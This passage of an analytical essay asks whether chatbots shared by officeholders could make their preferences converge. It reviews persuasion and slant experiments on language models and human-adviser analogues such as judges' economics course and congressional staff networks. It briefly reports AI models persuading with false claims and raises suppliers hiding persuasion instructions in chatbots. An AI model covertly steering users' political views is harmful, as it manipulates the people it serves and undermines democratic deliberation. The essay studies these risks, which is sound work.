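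The volume of claims also makes it hard for officials to follow the usual advice to check what chatbots give them. In the 2025 experiments, a separate AI model, whose ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the claims as accurate. The share was lower in the more persuasive conditions. For a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. If a fifth of 37 claims are wrong, a legislative assistant has to find about seven errors.

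The errors don't seem to be what persuades people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make information up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. In the 2026 experiments, though, false claims worked about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart. Whether people felt their partner had lied had almost no relation to the share of its claims that were inaccurate. So a false jobs figure might not sound false to B.

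These experiments also give some evidence on whether people end up closer together, which an average shift doesn't show. In the 2025 experiments, people who initially disagreed with the AI's side moved 15.2 points on average, compared with 9.4 for everyone. In the 2026 experiments, 48% of those who had opposed the AI's side ended up supporting it. The formula predicts this pattern, because if everyone moves the same fraction λ of the way towards one position, those furthest away move most. But people who already rate their agreement at 90 have little room to move up, which would also produce some of this pattern. In any case, the differences that narrowed were between people's positions, and nobody measured weights.

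### How long the shift lasts

One month after the first 2025 experiment, 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the 2026 experiments again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

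The one-month result gives a rough value for the daily fading rate in the previous section's formula. If about 39% of an effect is left after 30 days and it fades at a steady rate, about 3% of what remains wears off each day. With the same 5% shift per consultation, λ settles at roughly 0.6, and both B and C support the data centre. But the 5% is still an invented number, and these participants had talked to an AI instructed to persuade them.

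Persuasion can also have lasting consequences after its effect on people's choices fades. In the last of the 2026 experiments, the AI and the canvassers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for years. People who talked to the AI gave almost 15 pence more on average than those who talked to the canvassers. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation, but the charity still had the money from the first donation. Similarly, a law can stay in force after the opinions behind it have faded.

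### AI with and without instructions to persuade

The models in those experiments were instructed to persuade people. An officeholder's chatbot usually isn't, so for a shared adviser it matters more whether people who only want information adopt its leanings.

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, tested this on 1,523 American voters. They first asked 43 models to respond to real bills, Supreme Court cases and survey questions, and used the answers to estimate each model's leaning on each topic. Each voter then considered four proposals, on gun control, immigration, police and taxes. Voters answered some straight away, and others after a three-minute discussion with a model that leaned one way on the topic. Some of the models were instructed to argue their side, and others only to stay on the topic and behave naturally.

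Overall, the voters moved 3.5 percentage points towards the position of the model they had talked to. This average is weak evidence that a chatbot's leanings spread to its users, because it combines two very different results. Models instructed to argue moved people 10.6 points more than models that behaved naturally, which had no detectable effect (−0.2 points). The average is much closer to the second figure because the researchers held more conversations with the natural models.

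The null result is informative because the researchers decided beforehand what size of effect would matter, and their data rule it out. But they set that threshold fairly high, at an odds ratio of 1.25 in either direction, which is like raising support from 50% to about 56%. A smaller effect could exist, and it could grow in someone who consults a chatbot every day. Aldahoul and colleagues call that possibility an open question, since they questioned people only once, immediately after a short conversation.

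The result also concerns averages, which would not change if a natural conversation persuaded some people to support a proposal and the same number to oppose it. A chatbot that gave A, B and C the same forecast could make their beliefs more alike without shifting the average towards the side it favours.

Few officeholders will knowingly use a chatbot instructed to argue one side, but they could still end up with one. A supplier could put the instruction in the chatbot's hidden instructions. The experiment used a gentle instruction of this kind, and voters saw only what looked like an informational chat. If one supplier served both parties, the instruction would push A, B and C in the same direction. Officeholders can also give the instruction themselves by asking for the strongest case for a view they already hold. A's and C's positions would then move apart, or at least harden.

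Models differ in slant even when nobody steers them. Aldahoul and colleagues took the opening questions from about a thousand real political conversations with ChatGPT and put them to five models from other companies. Three more AI models judged whether each answer was conservative, liberal or neutral. They called 81% of ChatGPT's original answers neutral, and between 64% and 80% of the answers from each of the other models. Every model gave liberal answers more often than conservative ones, by a margin that ranged from 6 percentage points for ChatGPT's original answers to more than 23 for Mistral Large 3. These figures are rough because the judges often disagreed.

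Part of the models' left lean comes from a late stage of training, which turns a model that continues text into one that answers questions helpfully. One study compared three models from different developers before and after this stage. Their answers to survey questions were mostly near the political centre before it, but all three came close to the average for strong Democrats afterwards. This may be one reason Westwood and colleagues' respondents saw most models as leaning left.

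The slant was much less consistent when the models voted on real bills. On most of them, the models matched the usual Republican vote about as often as the usual Democratic one, perhaps because the text of a bill rarely makes clear which side is the liberal one. So a legislator may get advice with little party slant on a water bill, but more slanted advice on the principle of gun control.

None of these tests asked a model to summarise a document, as officeholders often do. The judges in the slant test saw only the question and the answers, so they could not have noticed what a summary left out.

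### Changing moral principles

People can change their positions because they learn new facts, so only an experiment that keeps the facts fixed can show whether they weigh their values differently. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) came closest to this in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*. They built two chatbots on GPT-4o. One reasoned by deontology, the view that some acts are wrong whatever their results. The other reasoned by utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best overall results.

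The test consisted of 20 moral dilemmas in which someone could cause harm. In ten of them the harm produces a better result overall, so the two views conflict. In the other ten it doesn't, so both views reject it. From the share of harmful acts a person rejects in each group, researchers can calculate how strongly the person follows each view:

U = (share rejected when harm doesn't pay) − (share rejected when it does)

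D = (share rejected when harm pays) / (1 − U)

Someone who rejects nine of the ten harmful acts that do more harm than good, and five of the ten that do more good than harm, has a utilitarian score U of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and a deontological score D of 0.5 / 0.6, or about 0.83. Counting only the dilemmas in which the two views conflict would not separate these tendencies, because a person who accepts harm there may be thinking about results or may have few objections to harm.

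In the first experiment, 124 people answered the dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the two chatbots before answering again, and two weeks after that they answered alone again. Each chatbot raised the score for its own principle and did not change the other score. Immediately after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on the deontological score and 0.98 on the utilitarian score, both large effects for an experiment of this kind. Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73.

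The dilemmas state what each act will lead to, as a researcher does with hypothetical bills, so a change in answers more likely reflects a change in what people value than in what they expect. But people may doubt that the harm would have the stated result, as Lyu and colleagues acknowledge. Participants also answered the same 20 dilemmas they had discussed, so some may have remembered the conclusions they reached with the chatbot instead of applying a new principle. Lyu and colleagues think two weeks is long enough to limit this, but new dilemmas would have been a better test.

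The second experiment tested whether the change carried over to topics the chatbots had not discussed. After going through the dilemmas alone or with one of the chatbots, 274 Americans said how much they agreed with 11 new policies and how likely they were to vote for them. The policies included abortion rights, gun restrictions, compulsory vaccination, the death penalty and government surveillance.

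The deontological chatbot made people more deontological, and more deontological people were less willing to support the policies. This indirect effect lowered agreement with ten of the 11 policies and willingness to vote for all 11. The utilitarian chatbot made people more utilitarian, but that had no clear effect on their view of any policy.

The policies that people turned against come from both left and right. Lyu and colleagues explain this by omission bias, the tendency to judge a harmful act more severely than an equally harmful failure to act. Approving a new policy is an act, so people who worry about doing wrong feel safer leaving things as they are. A shared adviser of this kind would make A, B and C more alike by making all of them more reluctant to pass anything, whereas people usually fear that officeholders will approve whatever the AI favours.

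Lyu and colleagues' explanation for the utilitarian result fits the data-centre example. People who judge policies by their results can still expect different results, so they don't all move in one direction. The study's participants shared a principle but had different beliefs about the policies' effects, because the chatbot never discussed the policies. An officeholder's chatbot would also supply forecasts. If A, B and C became equally utilitarian and accepted the same forecast for the data centre, they would have much less to disagree about.

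The policy result is weaker evidence than the result on the dilemmas. The researchers randomly assigned people's chatbots but not their moral outlooks, so people with high deontological scores may also differ in some other way, such as being more cautious in general, that explains their dislike of new policies. The participants rated the policies straight after the dilemmas, so nobody knows whether that effect lasted. Both chatbots were also instructed to reason by a single principle, unlike ordinary chatbots.

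### Suggested words

An AI can also influence people by suggesting the next few words as they write, without arguing with them. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had configured to favour one answer. Their posts leaned towards the assistant's opinion, and so did their answers to a survey afterwards.

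Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues tested this on political issues in a study published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. An earlier version, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, describes two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues while an AI suggested biased text. Their attitudes moved towards the views in the suggested text, and most of them didn't notice. The issues included the death penalty, standardised tests in schools and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

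Two other results from the study matter for officeholders. The AI's suggestions shifted people's attitudes more than ready-made arguments did, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*. The researchers think this is because people who accept a suggestion are in effect writing the opinion themselves, which earlier psychology research has found can change what people think. The researchers also warned some people before the task and others after it that the AI was biased, but Naaman told Scientific American that "nothing helped".

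The study measured positions on the issues, so it doesn't show whether people's weights or beliefs changed. But it weakens a common defence of writing with AI. Graham Leadbitter, a Scottish MP who writes speeches with AI, says he chooses the subject and the evidence himself. That protects him from an AI that makes up facts or picks them for him, but less so if the wording of a speech can change the opinion of the person writing it.

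How much this matters depends on how an office uses AI. An officeholder who asks for a complete draft is reading text they didn't write, much like the ready-made arguments that had a weaker effect. Staff who write with suggestions on the screen are closer to the people in the experiment. Staff also write most of the letters and speeches, so C's speechwriter may change their mind about farmland before C does.

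The researchers also built the bias in on purpose. Companies say that their autocomplete systems avoid open political opinions, and a tool without a built-in bias may have no effect of this kind. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of how such assistants affect writers' ideas, counters that an assistant must always choose which framings, examples and arguments to offer, even if nobody intended it to take a side. That unintended effect is harder to measure, because researchers first have to find out which way the tool leans. Aldahoul and colleagues' null result for natural conversations suggests that the effect may be small.

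### Belief offloading

Some researchers think the larger risk is gradual reliance on chatbots, which short experiments can hardly capture. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, call this belief offloading, in which people use an AI system to form, keep or revise a belief, whether or not they intend to. It is a special case of cognitive offloading, which means using something outside your head to save mental effort, such as keeping passwords on a computer.

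They set three conditions. The first is uptake: the person adopts the belief at least partly because of what the AI wrote, and would not have reached it on their own. The second is formation: the person reasons from the belief or acts on it. The third is integration: the belief lasts and keeps guiding what the person thinks and does in other situations.

Suppose a chatbot tells B that data centres usually revive nearby towns. B believes this because the chatbot said so, votes for the data centre, and a year later supports a second one in another district without asking the chatbot again. This case meets all three conditions. If B had instead asked the chatbot for the arguments on both sides and then decided, Guingrich and colleagues would call it delegation, because B would have handed over only the research.

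Their definition of belief offloading is not quite settled. They first write that an event must meet all three conditions to count, but later that earlier stages may already qualify and that integration only makes the offloading stable. The difference would affect any count of cases. An officeholder who acts on a chatbot's claim once and then forgets it has offloaded a belief only under the looser version.

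Belief offloading is a concept that has not been measured as a whole. Guingrich and colleagues ran no experiment, and they describe the size and direction of the effects as empirical questions. Some of the experiments above test parts of it. Random assignment can establish uptake, because people who talked to the AI ended up with different views from those who didn't. The donations to Save the Children show people acting on what the AI told them. Integration is the hardest to establish, because researchers have to follow people into situations that the AI never discussed. Lyu and colleagues came closest with their policy questions, but they asked those straight after the dilemmas.

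The concept of belief offloading doesn't separate beliefs about facts from the weight people give to different aims, so it can't settle whether shared advisers make officeholders want the same things or only know the same things. Guingrich and colleagues describe "value drift", in which people come to hold values they neither chose nor examined, but they leave open whether some beliefs, such as moral commitments, can be offloaded at all. If moral commitments can't be, officeholders who rely on the same chatbots could end up with the same facts and different aims.

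### From the public to officeholders

Many framing experiments have included politicians, but the people who talked to AI in the experiments above were voters, online survey participants and British adults paid to take part. Guntermann and Lenz's reanalysis showed that treatments that affect politicians often affect the public by a different amount, so the effect of AI on officeholders could be smaller or larger than its effect on these participants.

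The effect on officeholders may be smaller, partly because they usually know more about a bill than a survey participant does. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people with little knowledge of the issue and 5.4 among those with more. That difference is modest, and Aldahoul and colleagues found no clear difference by interest in politics or news reading. Party loyalty may protect officeholders more than knowledge does. The American voters moved about 6 points less when a model argued against their own party, although the researchers had expected no difference and want others to repeat the test before anyone relies on it.

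Officeholders also usually hear from the other side before they vote, whereas the participants talked to one persuader and then answered. Officeholders have usually stated their positions publicly too, and a politician who reverses a promise faces consequences that a survey participant doesn't.

A shift in opinion may also be too small to change a vote. Suppose 100 legislators rate a bill from 0 to 100 and vote for it if their rating is above 50. If their ratings are spread evenly, raising each one by ten points adds about ten votes. If half of them are at 20 and half at 80, because each party has settled its line, the same increase adds none. An AI adviser could change the result only on bills where many members are undecided, and most of these get little press attention.

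Other differences suggest a larger effect on officeholders. Many bills are technical, and an officeholder may have no opinion on them before consulting the chatbot, unlike a voter whom researchers ask about the death penalty or immigration. Officeholders also choose their own chatbot and return to it, while the participants used an unfamiliar one once or a few times. In the 2025 experiments, talking with GPT-4o moved people 41% more than reading a 200-word message by the same model. Wildberger's long sessions with Claude are therefore probably more persuasive than the quick summaries a colleague gets from a chatbot.

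Officeholders are also more likely to act on their new opinion at once, by voting or by announcing a position they then have to defend. A change of opinion that would have faded in a month can last much longer if the officeholder has given a speech about it. Staff consult chatbots more than officeholders do and pass on what they learn as their own advice, so a change in the staff's views may reach an officeholder who would have distrusted the same advice from an AI.

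An experiment on officeholders would be feasible, since Sheffer and Loewen recruited enough serving politicians for theirs, as did Hjort and colleagues. Legislative staff would be easier to recruit and more representative of the people who type the questions. The test with hypothetical bills would suit them, as long as the chatbot wasn't instructed to persuade and the staff used it for a whole legislative session.

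## What happened when officeholders shared human advisers

No one has run that experiment yet, so the nearest evidence comes from officeholders who shared human advisers. American judges took the same economics course, members of Congress hired one another's former staff, and congressmen in the early nineteenth century lodged together. Researchers could study their real votes and sentencing decisions, in some cases for years.

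Officeholders usually choose their advisers. If A and a colleague from another industrial district employ the same policy aide, they may vote alike because of the aide's advice, or they may have hired the aide because all three already wanted more jobs. The voting record would look the same either way, so this evidence is only as good as the researchers' method of separating an adviser's influence from the officeholders' choice of adviser.

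### The economics course for federal judges

In 1976 the legal scholar Henry Manne began running an economics course for American federal judges at beachside hotels. His centre paid the judges' expenses, with much of the money coming from corporations and conservative foundations. The course lasted three weeks at first and never less than two. Almost half of all federal judges took it between 1976 and 1999. In *Ideas Have Consequences*, Ash, Chen and Naidu (2024) linked the attendance lists to about 200,000 appeals court decisions and a million criminal sentences.

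The judges learned law and economics, which uses economic theory to analyse legal rules and evaluates them by how efficient they make the economy. Their teachers included Milton Friedman, a prominent advocate of free markets, but also Paul Samuelson, who was more liberal. George Priest, another regular instructor, recalled that Manne kept the liberals to harmless topics. "A liberal economist teaching supply and demand is hardly dangerous," he wrote.

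Judges who were already warming to free markets might have chosen to attend, and they would have ruled differently even without the course. Manne's admission rule makes this explanation less likely. He admitted judges in the order they applied, to avoid accusations of recruiting the judges his donors cared about or favouring appeals judges over trial judges. From 1977 until the late 1980s the course had more applicants than places, and late applicants had to wait for another session, so the year a judge attended depended partly on the queue. Republican appointees were slightly more likely than Democratic ones to attend, but party did not predict the year they attended.

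Ash and colleagues compared each judge's decisions before and after the course, and set that change against the change among colleagues on the same court who attended in other years. Suppose a judge voted against federal agencies in 40% of cases before the course and in 60% afterwards, while those colleagues went from 45% to 49% over the same period. The estimated effect is 20 − 4, or 16 percentage points. More generally,

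outcome = judge's usual level + court's level that year + γ × after + everything else

where "after" is 1 once the judge has taken the course and 0 before, and γ is the effect of the course. Comparing judges with themselves removes fixed differences such as party. The comparison with colleagues removes changes in the law, and because courts assign cases more or less at random, the judges who had attended should not have received different cases from the rest. Ash and colleagues left out judges who never attended, since their decisions were already following a different trend.

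| Outcome | Years around the course | All years |
|---|---|---|
| Economics language in appeals opinions | +0.36 standard deviations | +0.03 (unclear) |
| Appeals votes against labour and environmental agencies | +16 points | +17 points |
| Conservative appeals votes in economics cases | +30 points | +5 points (unclear) |
| Conservative appeals votes in other cases | +6 points (unclear) | +3 points (unclear) |
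| Convicted defendants who got a prison sentence | +6 points | – |

"Unclear" marks estimates that could easily be due to chance. Ash and colleagues measured language by how close each opinion's vocabulary was to words such as "externalities", "deterrence" and "efficiency". The effect on language was larger before 1987, when the ideas were newer. Prison sentences also became about 20% longer, though that estimate is less certain than the one for whether a defendant went to prison at all.

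The language effect disappears over all years because the judges in the comparison group also took the course at some point and eventually caught up. The result therefore doesn't mean that judges forgot what they had learned, and the method can't measure long-run effects.

The result for votes against agencies is the most relevant to checks, since these judges were reviewing the executive branch, but it is also the result there is the clearest reason to doubt. The judges' votes were already moving against the agencies in the three years before they attended. That trend disappears in several alternative analyses, including one that accounts for the share of a judge's colleagues who had attended. Still, Ash and colleagues concede that some judges may already have been moving toward these views and that the course reinforced them. The results for language and agency votes also hold when each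 judge's year counts equally but not when each case does, which gives more influence to busy courts and later years. The prison result holds either way, and the judges' sentences show no sign of a shift before they attended.

The 30-point estimate for economics cases comes from only 800 votes, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 56 points. Ash and colleagues used the much lower estimate of 5 points to calculate how much the course could have mattered. About 40% of appeals judges attended, so conservative votes would rise by 0.4 × 5, or 2 points. That is a tenth of the 20-point rise in conservative voting on those courts from the mid-1970s to the early 2000s. They chose a cautious effect size, but the 5-point estimate could itself be due to chance.

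By the late 1990s, at least one judge who had taken the course sat on the three-judge panel in about half of the appeals courts' cases. These judges wrote the lead opinion in 28,720 cases, and other judges on the same court had to treat those opinions as precedent. An adviser who persuades one judge can therefore affect the decisions of judges who never heard the advice.

### Whether the judges learned facts or changed their weights

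Ash and colleagues divide law and economics into facts about the effects of legal rules, explanations of past rulings, and the principle that judges should aim for efficiency. New facts would change a judge's beliefs, and the principle could change the weights a judge gives to different goals. Explanations of past rulings would give judges new vocabulary but little reason to decide a case differently, so the change in judges' language is weak evidence that their beliefs or weights changed.

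The usual economic test for negligence shows how facts and principle can lead to the same ruling. A company is at fault if it failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss. Suppose a guard for a factory machine would have cost $10,000, and without it there was a 1% chance of an injury costing $500,000. The expected loss was $5,000, so the factory was not at fault.

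A judge might rule against the factory before the course and for it afterwards. The judge may once have put the risk at 5%, which makes the expected loss $25,000, and then learned to estimate risks better. Or the judge may have accepted the 1% figure all along but counted a dollar of harm to a worker as three times as important as a dollar of cost to a company. That weighting made the harm $15,000, more than the price of the guard. The efficiency principle counts all dollars equally, so a judge who adopts it now gives the worker's injury less weight. Only this second change would be a change of preferences in the strict sense.

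The judges did not use more statistical language after the course, and may have used less. They seem to have taken up the concepts of economics more than its methods for estimating effects, which counts somewhat against the idea that they simply became better informed. But Ash and colleagues cite a study in which judges with economics training had fewer of their antitrust decisions appealed, so the training may have helped them get those cases right.

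Prison sentences are more revealing, because the course hardly dealt with criminal law. A false belief about one agency or industry can't explain why a judge sent more defendants to prison, so the judges must have taken something general from the course.

The general idea could have been deterrence. Until the economist Gary Becker wrote about crime in 1968, people mostly justified punishment as retribution or as a way to reform the offender. Becker argued that the penalty, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, should outweigh the gain from the crime. If the police catch one thief in ten, the penalty for a $200 theft should be worth more than $2,000. A judge who stops trying to reform thieves and starts trying to deter other people from stealing has new aims. But another judge may have wanted to prevent theft all along and only concluded that prison does so better. Both judges could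 hand down the same sentences, so we can't tell from the sentences whether a judge's aims changed.

Friedman wanted to legalise drugs, and Ash and colleagues find that the course had less effect on drug sentences (about 5 points, which could be chance) than on others (8 points). If the difference were real, it would suggest that judges absorbed some of their teachers' judgments about which acts deserve punishment, but it is well within what chance would produce.

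The judges' own accounts are mixed evidence on whether the course changed what they knew or what they wanted. Robert Carter, a trial judge who considered himself a social progressive, thought the economists had "Neanderthal views on race and social policy". But he said he had never thought through the idea that social good has a cost, and that the course led him to weigh the cost against the gain. He had apparently given costs little weight before, perhaps because he had not known about them. Grady Jolly, an appeals judge, wrote that when the law is unclear a judge tends to favour the party he sympathises with, and that the course gave him a principled alternative. That sounds more like a change in how he decided close cases than like new information. These quotations come from judges who liked the course, and a former director of the programme collected many of them.

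The people who ran the course also disagreed about its purpose. The director, Henry Butler, told judges that if they were doing their jobs right, economics should not change many of their results. Armen Alchian, one of the teachers, told them he was trying to change their "view of the world" and show them that things they thought were bad might not be.

Judges most likely gained both information and a new standard for using it, in proportions that nobody can work out from their decisions. The two may be especially hard to separate in economics, because the idea that a rule has hidden costs is both a factual claim and a reason to care about those costs. Ash and colleagues stress that nothing in the course was outside mainstream economics, yet the decisions moved in a conservative direction. They add that a course based on more recent economics would be quite different. The teachers' choice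 of topics could therefore work like an emphasis frame even if they taught nothing false.

The judges may not have become more alike, either. The estimates are averages, and if liberal and conservative judges both became 16 points more likely to vote against an agency, the gap between them stayed the same.

### Brazilian mayors and one research finding

*How Research Affects Policy* gives a much clearer example of information changing policy. In its experiment on tax reminder letters, telling mayors about research on the letters raised their use by 10 percentage points. The researchers chose at random which mayors to tell, so the mayors' own views could not affect who got the advice. The experiments covered 2,150 municipalities in 12 Brazilian states, according to *Informing Policy with Research in Brazil*, a summary by J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials.

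The researchers told mayors about a cheap way to collect taxes that people already owed, whereas the judges' teachers had offered a general principle. Hearing about it may have reminded some mayors that tax collection matters, which could explain part of the effect. But the simplest explanation is the researchers' own, that mayors fail to adopt some good policies because they haven't heard of the evidence.

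In a separate experiment, mayors and other officials were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, and they changed their beliefs when they learned them. They valued studies with larger samples more, but on average they valued studies from rich and poor countries equally, even though a result from a rich country may not apply in a poor Brazilian town. An adviser who gave many mayors a sound study from a place unlike their towns could lead them all to the same mistake.

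Shared information can also make officeholders act less alike at first. Suppose 30% of mayors would send the letters without hearing of the research and 40% would after hearing of it. The chance that two mayors make the same choice is then 58% (0.3² + 0.7²) without the research and 52% (0.4² + 0.6²) with it. Mayors would become more alike only once a clear majority followed the advice. Likewise, a chatbot that persuades a few legislators to support a bill almost everyone opposes will at first increase disagreement.

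### Staff who moved between offices in Congress

The mayors and judges had little control over what they heard, but members of Congress choose their own staff. In *The Effects of Congressional Staff Networks in the U.S. House of Representatives*, Montgomery and Nyhan studied the seven Congresses from 1997 to 2011. For each Congress, they used employment records to find pairs of House members who had employed the same person in that Congress or either of the two before it.

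They considered senior staff, such as chiefs of staff and legislative directors, and policy staff, such as legislative assistants and lawyers. For each member they took a left-right score based on the member's votes. They then estimated

score = what the member's characteristics predict + ρ × average score of linked members + everything else

The characteristics include party, race, gender and the district's vote for president. If ρ (rho) is above zero, members who shared staff voted more alike than those characteristics would predict.

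For senior staff alone, ρ was −0.003, indistinguishable from zero. For senior and policy staff together it was 0.028, with a plausible range of 0.013 to 0.047. Montgomery and Nyhan suggest that policy staff matter more for voting because they deal with the hundreds of minor bills that senior staff have no time for. However, their theory didn't specify in advance which staff to look at, and the two estimates are imprecise enough that the true values could be the same. The pattern was reversed for legislative effectiveness, a measure of how far members get their own bills, where the link was clear only for senior staff.

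The effect on voting is small. A ρ of 0.028 means that if the average score of a member's linked colleagues rises by one unit, the member's own score rises by 0.028 units. The two parties were typically about two units apart, so even if a member's linked colleagues all moved from one party's position to the other's, the member would move only about 0.06 units.

Some of this similarity may come from like-minded members hiring the same people rather than from influence, since an aide who leaves one office will probably look for a similar one. Montgomery and Nyhan tested this with staff too junior to advise on votes. If like-minded hiring explained the result, members who had shared these junior staff should also vote alike. The estimate was close to zero (0.006), but its plausible range includes 0.028, so the test can't rule out that explanation. They conclude that influence and like-minded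 hiring probably both play a part. The scores also have the scaling problem that can hide a shift everyone makes together.

An aide who changes offices brings contacts as well as knowledge and opinions. In 2004 George Nethercutt, a Republican from Washington state, wanted a law to protect the Wild Sky area. His legislative director had worked for Richard Pombo, who chaired the committee responsible. Nethercutt told a reporter that Pombo "understands my feelings" and would work with him on a bill. If the two then voted the same way, the link between their offices would have helped them reach an agreement, and neither would have had to change his mind about wilderness.

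House members who shared staff were almost always in the same party. Of the 12,938 people who held senior or policy jobs in members' offices, fewer than 50 worked for both Democrats and Republicans. In the Congress of 2001 to 2003, no shared staffer linked the two parties. So if shared staff made members vote more alike, they did so almost entirely within each party.

### Shared staff in three state legislatures

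In some state legislatures, one aide works for two or more legislators at the same time. Such an aide is more like a shared AI adviser than an aide who changes jobs is. In *Do State Legislative Staffer Networks Influence Roll-call Voting?*, Landgrave studied the lower houses of Arizona, Indiana and New Mexico between 2015 and 2018, measuring how often each pair of legislators voted the same way.

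Legislators who shared an aide did not agree more. Across the three states, pairs from the same party agreed on about 84% of votes if they had separate aides and 77% if they shared one. Pairs from different parties agreed on 67%. The difference between shared and separate aides was clearest in New Mexico. Landgrave's main analysis found no clear effect in Arizona and Indiana, though shared aides were linked to less agreement in all three states under a second statistical method.

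Like-minded hiring is less of a problem here, because a central personnel office assigns the aides and changes most of the assignments every year or two. The assignments weren't random, and aides worked only for legislators of the same party, so some similar legislators probably still shared an aide. But that would make shared aides look more influential than they were, so Landgrave could be fairly confident that sharing an aide did not increase agreement. He was more cautious about claiming that it caused the disagreement.

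Landgrave's explanation is that these aides are closer to clerks than to the "political professionals" of Congress. A US House member has about 20 personal staff, while a legislator in these three states has half an aide or less. Many aides leave within a session or two, before they know much about policy. They also have a duty of confidentiality, and only about 5% of the surveyed legislators with shared staff had ever asked an aide what another legislator was doing. Several aides told Landgrave they worked for one legislator in the morning and another in the afternoon, so the two legislators might rarely meet.

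So sharing an adviser is not enough to make two offices vote alike. An aide who answers letters for both has little chance to affect how either votes. Chatbots answer questions about policy, and in that respect they are more like congressional policy staff.

### Congressmen who lived together

Several studies had found that early House members who shared a Washington boardinghouse tended to vote alike. *Congress and Community* (Minozzi and Caldeira 2021) used residence records from 1801 to 1861 to test how much of this was because housemates influenced one another.

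Members tended to move in with colleagues who already agreed with them, and housemates who disagreed were more likely to move apart. So even if members had chosen their first lodgings at random, the pairs who stayed together for years would be those who agreed politically, and their similar votes would look to researchers like an effect of living together.

Minozzi and Caldeira weighted the pairs to make housemates and other members more comparable. They still found that living together increased agreement, but only by about half as much as earlier studies had reported. The effect was larger when the members had weaker ties and when one of them was new to the House. New members had probably settled fewer of their positions. A chatbot might likewise have the most influence on newly elected legislators, who also have the most to look up.

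They then studied members who died in office. Political disagreement can make a housemate move out, but it rarely causes a death, so a death separates housemates for a reason unrelated to politics. After a death, the survivors moved away from the positions their housemate had held. He seems to have kept them close to his views, and his influence seems to have faded after he died. If the housemates had permanently changed one another's weights, we would expect the survivors to have stayed closer to his positions. But they may also have voted with him out of friendship or as part of a bargain, and those reasons would have ended with his death.

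### Supreme Court clerks

Each US Supreme Court justice hires law clerks, usually recent graduates, who research cases and help write opinions. *Legal Rasputins?* (Bonica, Chilton and colleagues, 2019) estimated the clerks' ideology from their political donations and tested whether justices voted differently when they had different clerks.

The A-Mark Foundation's *How Much Influence Do Supreme Court Law Clerks Wield?* notes that justices tend to hire clerks who have worked for like-minded judges, so a conservative justice having conservative clerks doesn't show that the clerks influenced the justice. Bonica and colleagues instead used variation within each justice's career and the timing of hiring. Justices choose clerks before the term in which the clerks work, so a justice whose views change during a term can't have picked that term's clerks to match the change. However, a justice whose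 views had been drifting in one direction for years could still have picked clerks who fit that drift.

Bonica, Chilton and colleagues found that clerks had a modest influence on Supreme Court justices' votes overall and a substantial one in cases that were close, high-profile or legally important. An earlier draft, *Do Law Clerks Influence Voting on the Supreme Court?* (2016), put the overall effect at about 4% more conservative votes in a term with a justice's most conservative clerks than in one with the most liberal. *Law Clerk Influence on Supreme Court Decision Making*, an older study of 532 clerks, found a much larger influence, with a clerk's ideology appearing to matter about a third as much as the justice's own. That study controlled for the justices' policy preferences, but any error in measuring them could make a like-minded clerk look influential.

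Clerks had the most influence in the important cases. Bonica and colleagues therefore think that clerks persuade justices, since justices who simply left decisions to their clerks would presumably do so in minor cases. A close case also needs less persuasion to tip. Justices pay the most attention to the important cases, so careful attention to a decision may not protect an officeholder from an adviser's views.

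A clerk's arguments could change a justice's view of the facts, of what the law requires, or of which values should prevail, and the votes don't show which of these changed. Justices can also use clerks to test their own opinions. Antonin Scalia, a conservative, often hired one "counter-clerk" with more liberal views.

### How an AI adviser differs

Among human advisers, Manne's course had the widest reach, but it took 14 years to reach 40% of the judges in one branch of government. The average House member had less than one staff link to a colleague, and nearly all of these links were within the same party. A chatbot can reach legislators of both parties, ministers and judges within months of its release.

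Even if a chatbot influences each person no more than a shared aide does, its effect on the House as a whole can be larger. An aide who moves between two offices may pull their votes slightly together, but other aides pull other pairs in different directions, so these effects partly cancel out across the House. A chatbot that leans one way pulls everyone who follows its advice towards the same position.

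The course was more intensive than most conversations with a chatbot. Classes ran six days a week and could last from nine in the morning until ten at night. Two weeks at eight hours a day come to 96 hours, which Karsten Wildberger, who uses a chatbot for one or two hours a day, would reach in two or three months. But the judges spent that time with colleagues, studying a single body of ideas in a planned order under eminent teachers. Manne's centre also kept sending them material and inviting them to events, so some of the effect may come from years of contact. A minister who asks a chatbot about pensions on Monday and broadband on Tuesday has no syllabus, and is less likely to absorb one underlying principle from the answers.

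Ash and colleagues suspect that judges would have seen through crude pro-business propaganda. They think the course persuaded judges because academic norms obliged the economists to report what their analysis showed, even when donors might have preferred another answer. Officeholders who think a chatbot is neutral may trust it for similar reasons, although no professional reputation keeps its answers honest in the same way.

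Loyalty is the other large difference. House staff and Supreme Court clerks work for one person at a time, who chose them and can fire them. B's aide may misjudge what B's suburb wants, but the aide's job depends on B's success there. A chatbot company sells to both B and B's opponents, and loses little if B is defeated. B can tell the chatbot to look after the suburb's interests, as Jake Auchincloss's office does by giving its bot his published positions, but those instructions cover only what B thinks to mention.

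Human advisers do some things for officeholders that an ordinary chatbot doesn't. Pombo's former aide could help two offices agree on a bill because he knew people in both. A chatbot doesn't normally tell B what C asked, so it can't broker a deal between them. If a chatbot does lead A, B and C to vote alike, it has to be through the advice itself.

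## What keeps officeholders' preferences apart

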